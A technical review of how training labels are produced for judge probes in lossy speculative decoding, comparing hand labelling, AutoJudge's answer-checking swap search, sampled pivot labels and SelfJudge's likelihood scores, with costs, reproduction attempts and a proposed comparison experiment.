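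Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, and used about 800,000 of them for training after removing quality checks and steps that the annotators couldn't finish. At first, annotators judged several alternative versions of each step, and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. To save effort, they later read complete solutions and stopped at the first error. The researchers also chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current model rated highly, since these were the most informative. In a smaller experiment that used a large model in place of the annotators, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

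Having to label again for each new kind of task may be the larger burden for error probes. When Bachmann and colleagues removed the programming examples from their training data, accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval fell from 86.6% to 80.4%. The draft model alone scored 71.3%, so some of what the probe learned from other examples carried over to programming, but not enough to preserve the target model's quality. They concluded that new tasks need careful labelling of similar data.

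### What a labelling team should record

PRM800K is well documented, but Lightman and colleagues explain its "neutral" label in two ways. In the main text, it covers ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. In the appendix, it covers steps that are correct and easy to check but make no progress. Readers can consult the full instructions, which are public, to find out which is right. They can't do this for the judge dataset. When Garipov and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they found that neither the labels nor the code were available.

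A future dataset could avoid most of these problems if the team recorded the following:

- The written rule, with examples. It should cover tokens that repeat or build on a mistake, and mistakes that the answer later corrects. It should also list what annotators could see. Lightman and colleagues showed them the final answer but no worked solution, to avoid steering them towards one method, while Zheng and colleagues provided both.
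- Separate marks for the first mistake, its full extent, and later text that depends on it. Other researchers could then produce labels under any of the three readings above. Niu and colleagues did something similar for disputed cases, adding a tag to claims that might be true but did not appear in the source. If the marks refer to positions in the text, they will also work for a model that splits words into different tokens.
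- Labels from two people working independently, at least on a sample. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a dataset of deliberately altered sentences in three languages, two native speakers per language had 45 minutes of training and a written guide. Their kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The original labels are worth keeping, because the agreed ones no longer show which cases were difficult.
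- Agreement on whether an answer contains an error, on where the first one begins, and on the individual tokens, with kappa for the last. The share of discarded answers belongs here too, since discarding disputed answers leaves an easier dataset than the one the probe will face in use.
- The hours spent, the pay and the annotators' qualifications. These would let other teams estimate what it costs to label a new task.
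- The questions, the models' answers before and after correction, each annotator's marks and the final token labels, all in public. With these, another team could retrain the probe under a different rule without labelling anything again.

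## Trying to reproduce the hand-labelled result

Garipov and colleagues tried to rebuild the hand-labelled dataset behind Judge Decoding to compare it with AutoJudge, their automatic method. The probe they trained on this re-creation did worse than top-K acceptance. They concluded that hand labelling takes more work and gives worse training data. But their re-creation also differed from the original, and from AutoJudge, in ways unrelated to who did the labelling.

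### What was missing

Garipov and colleagues had to work from the description in Bachmann and colleagues' original paper because neither the data nor the code was available. For the same reason, Yoon and colleagues used AutoJudge instead of Judge Decoding as a baseline for SelfJudge. They write that the implementation details are not public either, but some of these details are in the paper. Bachmann and colleagues give the layer they used, the optimiser, the learning rate and the batch size. They don't give the questions, the labelled answers or the extra weight they put on error tokens in training.

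There is no sign of a release since then. Bachmann and colleagues' paper has a page on Hugging Face, where researchers share models and datasets, but in June 2026 the page linked to neither. This is weak evidence, since the team could have put the files elsewhere. But later papers also rely on AutoJudge. It is the only trained probe that Sun and colleagues compare with their method, and *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding*, from July 2026, uses AutoJudge's public code to represent all such probes.

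The re-creation seems to be the only outside test of the original result, and it failed. AutoJudge's own success supports the general idea that a linear classifier can tell harmful tokens from harmless ones, but it doesn't show that 500 hand-labelled questions are enough to train one.

### The re-creation

Garipov and colleagues chose 167 questions by hand, aiming for the variety and difficulty described in the original paper. They took 25 from ARC and 142 from Alpaca. Half of the Alpaca questions were mathematics problems and half were programming problems. Three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each answered every question, which gave 501 responses.

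The researchers then labelled every token in these responses as correct or incorrect. This took 8 to 10 hours, or about a minute per response. They ran the responses through Llama-8B to get the hidden states and trained the same kind of classifier as in AutoJudge, with the same settings.

In a test on GSM8K, with Llama-1B drafting for Llama-8B, the probe accepted fewer tokens than top-K acceptance and lost more accuracy. Its scores were therefore less useful than the target model's own ranking of tokens. AutoJudge did better than both methods.

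The team offers three explanations:

- People may label borderline tokens inconsistently, or overlook how a token interacts with later ones.
- People make mistakes when they label hundreds of responses.
- AutoJudge's search tests combinations of tokens, which is closer to what happens when the probe is in use.

These are all plausible, but the experiment doesn't test any of them. The team doesn't report labelling any response twice, so there is no measure of how inconsistent the labels were. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, call manual labels stable, but they don't measure consistency either.

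The labelling rule may have caused some of the inconsistency. In the original dataset, annotators marked mistaken tokens. In the re-creation, they judged whether accepting a token would lead to a wrong final answer, so they had to predict what a language model would do next. That is much harder to judge by reading than whether a token is mistaken. A capable target model often recovers from a serious error, so marking an obvious mistake may be right under the original rule but wrong under the new one. The new rule is also unclear for many programming answers, which have no single final answer to check.

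### Differences from the original

The table compares the original, the re-creation and AutoJudge's main GSM8K experiment.

| | Original | Re-creation | AutoJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500, from ARC, Alpaca and new ones | 167, from ARC and Alpaca | about 7,500 GSM8K training problems |
| Source of the text | Several models, including Mistral-Large-2, Llama-8B and Llama-405B | Llama-1B, 8B and 70B | The target model, with draft tokens swapped in |
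| Correct and wrong answer for each question | Yes | Not described | Not needed |
| Tokens labelled | All | All | Mismatches only |
| Meaning of an error label | The token is mistaken | A reader expects a wrong final answer | The final answer changed when tested |
| Training tokens | About 30,000 | Not reported | About 130,000 |
| Error labels among them | About 1,400 | Not reported | About 26,000 |
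| Target model supplying hidden states | Llama-70B or 405B | Llama-8B | Llama-8B or 70B |
| GSM8K accuracy against top-K | Higher | Lower | Higher |

The size of the target model stands out because Bachmann and colleagues list it as a limitation of their method. They say the target model must be large enough to judge accurately, and that speed-ups would be harder to get with Llama-8B. They report results only for probes on Llama-70B and Llama-405B. The re-creation therefore tested hand labels at a model size where the original team had already predicted difficulty.

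This can't be the whole explanation, because AutoJudge also works with Llama-8B as the target. Llama-8B's hidden states must contain enough information to sort GSM8K mismatches, at least when the probe is trained on them. A small model may be a bigger handicap when the probe has to generalize from other questions. The original probe did generalize to GSM8K, but it used a much larger model's hidden states.

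Garipov and colleagues don't describe giving each question both a correct and a wrong answer, so their dataset may contain hard questions with three wrong answers and easy ones with three correct answers. Llama-1B probably also made more errors than Llama-70B. A classifier trained on such data could partly learn to recognise hard questions or the weakest model's style. Llama-1B wrote all the draft tokens in the GSM8K test, so a probe that had learned to treat its style as a sign of error would reject too many of them. This could also explain the low acceptance, but nobody has checked.

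Bachmann and colleagues also gave error tokens extra weight in training to make up for their rarity, while AutoJudge's classifier appears to use no such weights. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because Garipov and colleagues try many thresholds for AutoJudge, which corrects much of unweighted training's bias towards accepting tokens.

A less visible problem is the penalty on large weights, which stops a classifier from fitting accidental patterns. In scikit-learn, the software library the team used, the same penalty setting has a stronger effect on a smaller dataset. If the team reused a value chosen for 130,000 examples, the penalty may have been too strong for the hand-labelled data. On AutoJudge's own data, however, the exact value made little difference.

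### Differences from AutoJudge

AutoJudge had a big advantage in the comparison because it was trained on GSM8K's training problems, which come from the same benchmark as the test, while the hand-labelled probe was trained on 71 mathematics questions from Alpaca. AutoJudge's labels also covered only mismatches, the tokens the probe has to judge in use. Both models would have chosen most of the tokens in an ordinary response, so a probe trained on every token can do well by treating any surprising token as an error. That rule is unreliable at mismatches, where even a harmless synonym is surprising.

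Like the re-creation, the original labelled every token and didn't use GSM8K questions, so these two differences from AutoJudge can't on their own explain why the original succeeded and the re-creation failed. But they make it unfair to attribute AutoJudge's lead to automatic labelling.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* shows how much the choice of training problems can matter when the labelling method stays the same. Its authors trained several AutoJudge probes on different mixtures of GSM8K and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and averaged the results over four thresholds:

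| GSM8K : LiveCodeBench | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens accepted per check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 83.1% | 8.6 |
| 5 : 5 | 74.6% | 9.7 |
| 1 : 9 | 64.5% | 10.6 |

MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems. The drop of almost 19 points is partly because the probes trained mostly on code were less strict and accepted more tokens. They may also have had less training data, because LiveCodeBench has only 880 problems, and each setting had only one run. Even so, a large gap between two probes can arise without a difference in who labelled the data. AutoJudge's probes also do badly on some tasks they were not trained for, so the re-creation's failure on GSM8K is not unique to human labels.

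The difference in the number of labels is probably less important. Yoon and colleagues trained an AutoJudge probe on only 14,896 labels, from GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, of which apparently about 1,300 were errors. That is close to the original hand-labelled dataset's 1,400. They used the same pair of models as the re-creation, and got these results on GSM8K:

| Method | Accepted length | Accuracy |
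|---|---|---|
| Standard speculative decoding | 9.1 | 80.7% |
| AutoJudge, threshold with the best F1 score | 11.6 | 78.4% |
| Top-K acceptance, K = 2 | 14.6 | 71.2% |

(The F1 score balances missed errors against false alarms.) AutoJudge lost about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy for each extra token accepted, and top-K acceptance lost about 1.7. The comparison is rough because the two methods accepted different numbers of tokens, but a small set of labels from the right task can evidently be enough to train a useful probe. The re-creation may have had even fewer error labels. It would have had about 750 if half of its responses were wrong and each wrong response contained three error tokens.

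The most likely explanation is a combination of questions from other tasks, a small target model, and a labelling rule that people can't apply reliably. Human error may be another cause. The experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### A comparison that would settle it

As a first check that needs no new annotators, researchers could run AutoJudge's search on the same 167 questions and train a probe on the resulting labels. The 96 questions from ARC and the mathematics part of Alpaca should mostly have answers that a program can compare, but the programming questions would need tests. If this probe also did worse than top-K acceptance, the hand labels would probably not be the main cause of the failure.

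A full comparison would use the same tokens, the same text before them and the same hidden states for both kinds of label. It could go as follows:

1. Run the automatic search on 500 GSM8K training problems, with Llama-1B drafting for Llama-8B, and save every token it tests along with the preceding text. Garipov and colleagues found about 17 mismatches per problem, so this would give roughly 8,700 tokens. At their speed of 65.6 seconds per problem, it would take about nine hours.
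2. Have at least two people label the same tokens independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They should see the rest of the sentence, because it is often impossible to judge a token such as "He" or "6" alone. They should not see the new final answer, which would reveal the automatic label.
3. Ask them two separate questions: whether the token states something wrong, and whether it would change the final answer. The first follows the original rule and the second is close to the re-creation's.
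4. Run the automatic search several more times with random sampling. It is not a perfect standard either: Sun and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the critical tokens it identified were critical in all four of their trials.
5. Train a separate probe on each set of labels, and choose the strength of the weight penalty separately for each. Then compare their accuracy on GSM8K's test problems at the same accepted length, with top-K acceptance as the baseline.

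At five seconds per token, step 2 would take each person about 12 hours, not much more than the re-creation took.

The labels would be useful even before anyone trained a probe. If the annotators mostly agreed with each other but not with the automatic search, the two methods would be measuring different things, and more careful annotators wouldn't help. If the annotators often disagreed with each other, the labels would be noisy, and a majority vote among more people might improve them. The second question in step 3 would also test how well people can predict whether a token changes the answer, since the re-creation relied on such predictions.

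The test set would have to be large enough to detect differences in accuracy between the probes. GSM8K has about 1,320 test problems, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Testing every probe on the same problems makes the comparison more precise. With only 500 training problems, though, a probe's accuracy also depends on which 500 are used, so it would be worth repeating the training on several samples of the labelled problems.

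To also test Bachmann and colleagues' claim, the comparison would need a larger target model and a second set of training questions from outside GSM8K. With Llama-8B drafting for Llama-70B, the automatic search took Garipov and colleagues 706 seconds per problem, or about 98 hours for 500 problems. The human labels for whether a token is mistaken could be reused, because they don't depend on the target model. Researchers could run the same labelled text through both models and see whether the larger model's hidden states give a better probe.

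## Labelling by swapping a token and checking the final answer

Instead of using a human annotator, AutoJudge labels a token by swapping in the draft token and checking whether the final answer changes. Garipov and colleagues ran this experiment once per token, while Ziashahabi and colleagues ran it several times and compared success rates. Both methods label some tokens wrongly by chance and need a lot of compute when the target model is large or its responses are long.

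### The search, line by line

Garipov and colleagues' Algorithm 1 takes a question and the two models, and returns a list of mismatches labelled as critical or harmless. With greedy decoding it works as follows:

1. The target model writes a full response, and the software extracts the final answer (lines 4 and 5).
2. The draft model reads that response in a single parallel pass. At each position, the software notes which token the draft model would have written next (line 6). The positions where this differs from the response are the mismatches (line 7).
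3. The software takes the earliest mismatch (line 9), puts the draft model's token there, and has the target model write everything after it (line 10). It then extracts the new answer (line 11).
4. If the new answer is equivalent to the old one, the token is harmless (line 13). The new response replaces the old one (line 14), and the draft model reads it to find the mismatches again (line 15).
5. If the answer is different, the token is critical (line 17), and the old response stays as it was.
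6. In both cases the search moves on to the next mismatch to the right (line 19), and stops when none are left.

Here is an invented example. A box holds 12 pencils, and Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 6 pencils. How many does she have left? The target model writes:

> 3 boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. 36 − 6 = 30. Answer: 30

The draft model would have written "contain" instead of "hold", "32" instead of the first "36", and "Total" instead of "Answer". The search then takes four rounds.

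| Round | Target's token | Draft's token | Target model's continuation after the swap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | contain | 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. 36 − 6 = 30. Answer: 30 | harmless |
| 2 | 36 | 32 | pencils. Wait, 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. Answer: 30 | harmless |
| 3 | Wait | 32 | − 6 = 26. Answer: 26 | critical |
| 4 | Answer | Total | : 30 | harmless |

The third mismatch did not exist at the start. It appeared because the search kept "32" in round 2, and the target model then added a correction. Where the target model writes "Wait", the draft model would go straight on with "32 − 6". That leads to 26, so the search puts "Wait" back. The final response is:

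> 3 boxes contain 3 × 12 = 32 pencils. Wait, 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. Total: 30

If the probe reproduced the labels perfectly, the two models would together write exactly this text under greedy decoding. The training examples therefore come from the kind of text the probe will see in use, where some draft tokens have already been accepted.

### Why testing each token alone fails

Testing the three original mismatches separately would be simpler and faster, since all the tests could run at the same time, but it would find nothing critical in the example, even though the draft model gets the problem wrong. Each mismatch on its own leaves the answer at 30, because the target model corrects "32" when it writes the rest itself. The draft model alone would write "3 boxes contain 3 × 12 = 32 pencils. 32 − 6 = 26. Total: 26".

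This explains why separate tests in the preliminary experiment labelled fewer than 1% of tokens as critical. Garipov and colleagues write that the sequential search found substantially more, but they give no figure for the same pair of models.

The sequential search is guaranteed to find at least one critical token if the two models give different answers when each works alone. If it found none, it would have kept every swap and stopped only when no mismatches were left, so the final response would be word for word what the draft model would have written alone. Each swap would also have preserved the answer, so this response would have the same answer as the target model's, which contradicts the assumption that the answers differ.

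The argument requires that if answer A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This holds for numbers and test results. It can fail when a language model judges whether two essays are equally good, because many small changes, each judged to leave the essay equally good, could add up to a large one.

The search doesn't guarantee the smallest set of critical tokens. Finding that set would require trying combinations of swaps, and 17 mismatches have 2^17, or 131,072, combinations even if no swap creates a new mismatch. Garipov and colleagues instead test each mismatch only once. In the pencil problem, this makes the response longer than it needs to be. Rejecting "32" in round 2 would also have required only one token from the target model, and the response would not have needed a correction.

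The search could also start from the draft model's response and swap in target tokens until the answer matches. An exhaustive search would give the same labels in either direction. The team considered it easier for a search that never backtracks to simplify a correct solution than to repair a wrong one.

### What changes with random sampling

Under greedy decoding, the target model always continues the same text in the same way, at least in principle. If it samples at random, the answer can change through luck alone. Garipov and colleagues deal with this by separating the randomness from the choice of token. For each possible next token, the software takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number, and the token with the highest total wins:

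next token = the i that maximises log P(i) + g(i)

If the random numbers g(i) follow a Gumbel distribution, each token's chance of winning is exactly its probability. Suppose the target model gives "*" a probability of 0.7 and "times" 0.3. The logarithms are −0.36 and −1.20, so "times" wins only if its random number is at least 0.85 higher than that of "*", which happens 30% of the time.

The software computes these random numbers from the fixed seed, the question and the text so far. A swap changes the text, so the two answers are in effect separate attempts. If the original answer was right and the target model succeeds 90% of the time from that point, a harmless swap will still change the answer 10% of the time. Computing the random numbers from the position instead of the text would probably help, because the continuation would then use the same random numbers as the original.

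The main GSM8K experiments avoid this problem by using greedy decoding, but greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable either. Standard speculative decoding should produce the same greedy text whatever the draft length. When the team varied that length in vLLM, accuracy on 132 GSM8K problems ranged from 93.9% to 95.4%, a difference of two problems. The likely cause is rounding, since adding the same numbers in a different order at 16-bit precision gives a slightly different result, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The team measured accuracy with a more stable program and used vLLM only to measure speed.

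Greedy decoding tests only one continuation, even when it is perfectly repeatable. A harmless synonym can lead the target model into a slightly different solution that contains an error, and the search then labels the synonym as critical. Repeating the search would produce the same wrong label.

### How many critical tokens the search finds

About 20% of the 130,000 or so mismatches from GSM8K's training problems were critical, which is three or four per problem.

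LiveCodeBench has no separate training set, so the team divided its 880 programming tasks into five parts. For each part, they trained a probe on the other four and tested it on that one. Each probe was trained on about 27,000 mismatches (38 per task), but only about 5% of these, or roughly 1,350 tokens, were critical. Bachmann and colleagues probably had about as many error tokens in their hand-labelled dataset.

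The lower share for programs may partly come from comparing them by their test results. If the target model's program already fails, many swaps will leave it failing in the same way, and the search will label those tokens as harmless even if they introduce new bugs. Programs also contain names and comments that can change without affecting any test. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

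### Using several continuations per token

Ziashahabi and colleagues' labels depend less on a single continuation. Their procedure builds up a response one token at a time:

1. The draft model proposes the next token. If the standard speculative rule accepts it, the token stays and gets no label.
2. If the rule rejects it, the target model writes N continuations from the text without the draft token and N from the text with it. The software checks each final answer against the correct one.
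3. Call the two success rates U_base and U_cand. The token is a pivot if U_cand < α × U_base, with α = 0.8.
4. If the token is not a pivot, a Gemini model checks the reasoning in the successful continuation of median length, and can still make the token a pivot.
5. A harmless token stays in the response. For a pivot, the target model supplies a replacement, as in standard speculative decoding. The procedure then moves on to the next position.

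Like AutoJudge, this method tests each token after earlier draft tokens have passed. Math-Shepherd applied a similar method to whole reasoning steps earlier, in 2023. It has a model finish a solution several times from each step and checks how often the model reaches the correct answer.

With Qwen3-8B as the target model and Qwen3-0.6B as the draft model, the procedure produced 32,619 labels from GSM8K's training problems. Of these, 3,657 (11%) were pivots. The team doesn't report how many of the pivots came from the Gemini check in step 4. That check can only add pivots, so it can't cause the probe to accept a harmful token, but it can make the probe stricter than necessary.

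To limit computation, the team turned off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. They turned it back on for testing, so the probe was trained on short answers and tested on long ones. This could be one reason it lost more accuracy on the difficult AIME competition problems than on GSM8K.

### How often chance produces a pivot

The sampling error of an estimated success rate depends on the number of continuations, N. Ziashahabi and colleagues don't state N, so the calculation below assumes ten with the draft token and ten without. It also assumes that the token is harmless, with a true success rate of 90% either way. The token is labelled a pivot if the number of successes with it is less than 0.8 times the number without it.

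| Successes without the token | Chance of this | Successes with the token that make it a pivot | Chance of this | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 7 or fewer | 7.0% | 2.45% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 7 or fewer | 7.0% | 2.72% |
| 8 | 19.4% | 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| 7 or fewer | 7.0% | 5 or fewer | under 0.2% | 0.01% |

The last column adds up to about 5.4%. Harmless tokens greatly outnumber harmful ones, so even this low rate would produce many false pivots. Among 30,000 harmless tokens, about 1,600 would be false pivots, compared with 3,657 pivots in the whole dataset. The true number of false pivots is probably lower, because Qwen3-8B is likely to succeed almost every time on many GSM8K problems, and false pivots are rare on those.

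How often harmless tokens are mislabelled as pivots depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. With ten continuations per token, a harmless token is mislabelled 1.1% of the time if the success rate is 95%, 23% if it is 70%, and 28% if it is 50%. A probe trained on these labels could partly learn to recognise hard problems and reject too many harmless tokens on them, which would slow generation without reducing accuracy.

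The labels also miss real pivots, especially those near the limit. A token that lowers the success rate from 90% to 70% should count as a pivot, since the limit is 72%, but with ten continuations for each rate, the method would identify it only 53% of the time. It would identify a token that lowers the rate from 90% to 50% in 90% of cases.

Raising the number of continuations from ten to twenty each lowers the rate of false pivots at 90% success from 5.4% to 2.1%. But even ten each means twenty continuations per labelled token, whereas AutoJudge needs one. Labelling 32,619 tokens this way takes about 650,000 continuations, roughly five times as many as AutoJudge needed for 130,000 mismatches.

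### How stable are AutoJudge's labels?

Sun and colleagues report that 25.4% of tokens "maintain consistent criticality" in their four trials, but they don't define which tokens the percentage covers. We therefore can't conclude from this figure that three quarters of the labels were unreliable.

The figure is most likely the share of tokens critical in at least one trial that were critical in all four. The chart's caption describes an analysis of critical tokens, with the consistently critical ones at "Level 4". The figure can't plausibly be the share of all mismatches that received the same label four times. If about 20% of mismatches are critical in each trial, as in Garipov and colleagues' data, completely random labels would agree in all four trials 41% of the time (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), mostly because the same token came out as harmless each time. The figure also can't be the share of all mismatches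 that were critical in every trial, because that can't be higher than the 20% in a single trial.

On this reading, the percentage makes a single set of labels look worse than it is. Each new trial adds more tokens that were critical once by chance, so the percentage falls as the number of trials grows. Suppose that 108 out of 1,000 mismatches are critical in every trial, and that each of the other 892 has a 10.4% chance of being labelled critical in any one trial:

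- In one trial, about 201 tokens are critical: the 108 stable ones and about 93 others. The stable ones make up 54%.
- Over four trials, about 425 tokens are critical at least once. The stable ones make up 25.4%.

Real tokens won't split into two groups like this, but the example shows that the reported figure is compatible with about half of the critical labels in a single run being stable. That figure is also far above chance, since if the labels were entirely random, only about 0.3% of the tokens that were ever critical would be critical all four times.

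Half is still a lot of noise. In the example, keeping only tokens that are critical in at least three of the four trials would leave about 4 of the 892 chance labels, but it would take four times as much compute. Sun and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in generation, but they don't report how they sampled or how they matched tokens between trials. If they sampled at random, labels made with greedy decoding would vary less from run to run, although each would still depend on a single continuation.

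AutoJudge's probe beats top-K acceptance on GSM8K despite the noise in its training labels. Random label errors have no consistent relationship to the hidden states, so a simple classifier trained on 130,000 examples can average out much of this noise. Training on a smaller dataset, such as the one from LiveCodeBench, averages out less of it.

### What the labels cost

The published figures are hard to compare because they are in different units and come from different hardware. The last column of the table converts them using GSM8K's roughly 7,470 training problems.

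| Source | Target model | Reported cost | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garipov and colleagues | Llama-8B | 65.6 seconds per problem | 136 hours in total |
| Garipov and colleagues | Llama-70B | 706.4 seconds per problem | 1,466 hours in total |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-70B | about 2,700 GPU-hours | 1,300 GPU-seconds per problem |
| Garipov and colleagues | Llama-405B | about $800 | 11 cents per problem, if the run covered them all |

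The 8B target and its 1B draft model fit on one Nvidia A100 GPU, so 136 hours is 136 GPU-hours. For the 70B target, Garipov and colleagues don't state how many GPUs worked on each problem. The weights alone take about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and each A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so they needed at least two. The total would be about 2,900 GPU-hours with two, or about 5,900 with four, as in their speed tests. Sun and colleagues' 2,700 GPU-hours is therefore in line with the original paper. Their software may have been somewhat more efficient, since they used L40 GPUs, which are generally slower than A100s at generating text.

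The $800 looks low for a model almost six times as large. For that run, the team paid a company to generate the continuations. This is possible because the search needs only text from the target model, while the draft model, which has to process each response, can run locally. The service returns text instead of tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the tokens in the local copy of a response may differ from those the target model produced.

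Commercial services are cheaper because they process many requests at once. Garipov and colleagues' own 70B runs divided the model between GPUs in a simple way that leaves most of them idle while one works through its layers. A rough calculation suggests how much time this wastes. If a GSM8K response has about 200 tokens and continuations start halfway through on average, 17 continuations come to 1,700 tokens, or about 2,000 with the first response and some allowance for longer ones. In the team's speed tests, vLLM with standard speculative decoding generated 72 tokens per second from the 70B model on four A100s. At that speed, a problem would take 28 seconds instead of 706, and the whole training set would take about 230 GPU-hours. Processing several problems at once would reduce the GPU-hours further.

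Sun and colleagues call both this search and hand labelling "prohibitive", but the search's 2,700 GPU-hours are spent only once. On GSM8K, Garipov and colleagues' probe made the 70B model about 1.5 times as fast as it was with standard speculative decoding, with a loss of about two points of accuracy. That speedup saves a third of the GPU time, so the savings would equal the time spent on the search after about 8,100 GPU-hours of use, or six weeks on eight GPUs. This assumes that the service handles only the kind of task that the labels cover. A new task needs a new search. For LiveCodeBench, the 70B model took 449 seconds per problem, or about 110 hours for all 880.

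### Shorter continuations for longer responses

The cost rises steeply with the length of the response, because a longer response has both more mismatches and more text to regenerate after each one. If a response has L tokens and a share m of them are mismatches, the search generates roughly

m × L × L/2 = mL²/2

tokens. A response ten times as long therefore costs a hundred times as much. For 2,000 tokens with the same share of mismatches as on GSM8K, the search would generate about 170,000 tokens per problem. Models that reason at length can write tens of thousands of tokens for one problem, which puts a full search out of reach for most teams.

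*R2R* (2025) avoids this growth by generating only short continuations. Its aim differs slightly from that of speculative decoding. A small model writes most of the text, and a trained router switches to a large model only for tokens where the small model's choice would take the reasoning in a different direction. To label a mismatch, R2R generates a continuation from each model's token, and a verifier checks whether the two differ in meaning. If each continuation were 50 tokens long (an invented figure), the 2,000-token response would need about 17,000 tokens instead of 170,000, and the total would grow only in proportion to the response's length.

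*R2R* reports that the resulting router ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model at comparable accuracy, with the large model doing less than 15% of the work. The router also did better than R1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, while using fewer than 7 billion parameters per token on average. These results show that labels can be useful without a check of the final answer, but they don't isolate the labels' contribution.

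Two continuations can differ in meaning and still both reach the right answer, for example if one solves a problem with algebra and the other by trying out numbers. The verifier could label the token as critical anyway, and the large model would then step in more often than it needs to. The verifier could also miss a harmful token if the error shows up late. Suppose the small model writes "let x be the number of boxes" where the large model would let x be the number of pencils. Both continuations may look sound for 50 tokens, and the error may appear only when the small model gives x as the final answer. AutoJudge always runs its continuations to the end, so it would catch this error if the target model made it when finishing the response.

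## Labelling with likelihoods or with another language model

AutoJudge needs a final answer that a program can check, but many tasks, such as summarising an article or writing a biography, don't have one. For these tasks, researchers have either measured how well a swapped token fits the text around it or asked another language model to find the errors.

### Scoring a swap by likelihood

SelfJudge, the method of Yoon and colleagues, finds the mismatches in the target model's response in the same way as AutoJudge. But instead of having the target model write a new ending after each swap, SelfJudge leaves the rest of the response as it was and measures how plausible the draft token is in that place. Write y for the target model's token, z for the draft model's token, and "before" and "after" for the text on either side. The score is

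s = log P(z | before, after) − log P(y | before, after)

A language model can't compute these probabilities directly, because it predicts each token only from the text before it. But each one equals the probability of the complete text divided by the probability of the two sides with any token between them. The divisor is the same for z and y, so it cancels:

s = log P(before, z, after) − log P(before, y, after)

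A language model can compute the probability of a complete text by multiplying its next-token probabilities. The probability of the text before the swap also cancels, which leaves

s = [log P(z | before) − log P(y | before)] + [log P(after | before, z) − log P(after | before, y)]

The first bracket, the prefix term, compares how likely the two tokens are given the text so far. The second, the suffix term, compares how well the following text fits after each token. SelfJudge labels a swap as acceptable if s is above a cut-off.

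In the problem about Adlai's animals, the target model writes "2 dogs have 4 legs each, so 2 dogs have 2 * 4 = 8 legs". The table shows the score calculation for two swaps, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| | "*" → "times" | "4" → "2" in "4 legs each" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original token | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the replacement | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prefix term | −2.9 | −2.9 |
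| Probability of the following text after the original | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the following text after the replacement | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| Suffix term | −0.1 | −6.2 |
| Score | −3.0 | −9.1 |

The prefix terms are the same, but the response then multiplies by 4, which makes little sense after "2 legs each". A cut-off of −5 would accept "times" and reject the wrong number.

Yoon and colleagues used the next 20 tokens as the suffix. Of the lengths they tried, 20 tokens gave the highest accuracy and no suffix gave the lowest. Without a suffix, the score depends only on the probabilities of the two tokens, so it can't distinguish the two swaps in the table. A much longer suffix would probably add little, because after "2 * 4 = 8 legs", the earlier "4" hardly helps the model predict what comes next.

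The team also proves that there is less uncertainty about a token given the text on both sides than given only the text before it. This follows directly from their assumption that the later text carries some information about the token. The result concerns which token was originally there, so it doesn't show that a high-scoring replacement is harmless.

Labelling is fast because the target model only has to process a few tokens for each swap. The team produced 69,432 labels for Llama-8B from 1,220 prompts in 8 hours on Nvidia V100 GPUs, or about 0.4 seconds per label. AutoJudge took about 20 seconds per label on the same type of GPU. The prompts came from GSM8K, LiveCodeBench and Dolly15k, a set of general instructions that includes summaries and creative writing.

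For Llama-70B, SelfJudge produced 53,318 labels in 8.5 hours on four H100 GPUs. Yoon and colleagues give 120 hours for AutoJudge on the same dataset, but this is probably an estimate, since they also write that AutoJudge didn't finish in time. Many of the Dolly prompts also have no final answer for AutoJudge to check.

### The cut-off still comes from checked answers

SelfJudge still uses answer checking to choose its cut-off. Yoon and colleagues ran AutoJudge on 100 GSM8K problems and looked at the scores of the tokens it labelled as critical. At the rates Garipov and colleagues report, this would take only about two hours on one A100 GPU and give some 340 critical tokens. But the same cut-off then applies to every kind of text, and a value that works for school mathematics may be too strict or too loose for a news summary. A team could instead choose the cut-off from a few hundred hand-labelled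 swaps of the kind it cares about.

The published formula for the cut-off also appears to be wrong. The stated aim is for SelfJudge to reject every token that AutoJudge rejects, but the formula sets the cut-off at the 0.1 quantile of the critical tokens' scores. Only 10% of those tokens score below that value, so SelfJudge would accept the other 90%. The formula would need the 0.9 quantile to reject 90% of them.

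The team probably used the stricter value, since their counts imply that about 39% of the 69,432 labels were "error". A cut-off that rejected only a tenth of the critical tokens should have rejected an even smaller share of the harmless ones, which presumably score higher, so the total would be below 10% unless scores were much lower on the other datasets.

### Similar wording does not guarantee a correct answer

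A swap can fit the next 20 tokens and still make the response wrong. In programming tasks, one of the swaps that SelfJudge's trained probe accepted most often was "!=" for "==", which turns a test for equality into a test for inequality. The probe accepted it three times. The program may still work if it also reverses the two branches, but if it doesn't, the mistake may not be visible within 20 tokens. These were the probe's decisions, so the fault may lie with the probe and not with the labels.

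The score can also be too strict. Suppose the response begins "Let's add the legs" and the draft model would have begun with "To" instead of "Let". "To add the legs" would be a fine opening, but SelfJudge keeps the original text after the swap. This produces the nonsensical "To's add the legs", so the harmless swap gets a very low score. AutoJudge avoids this because the target model writes a new continuation.

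Keeping the text fixed can help catch errors that the target model would later correct. Garipov and colleagues found that a capable target model can correct even a serious error when it continues the response, so AutoJudge may label that error as harmless. SelfJudge doesn't let the target model write a correction, so a wrong number can still get a low score.

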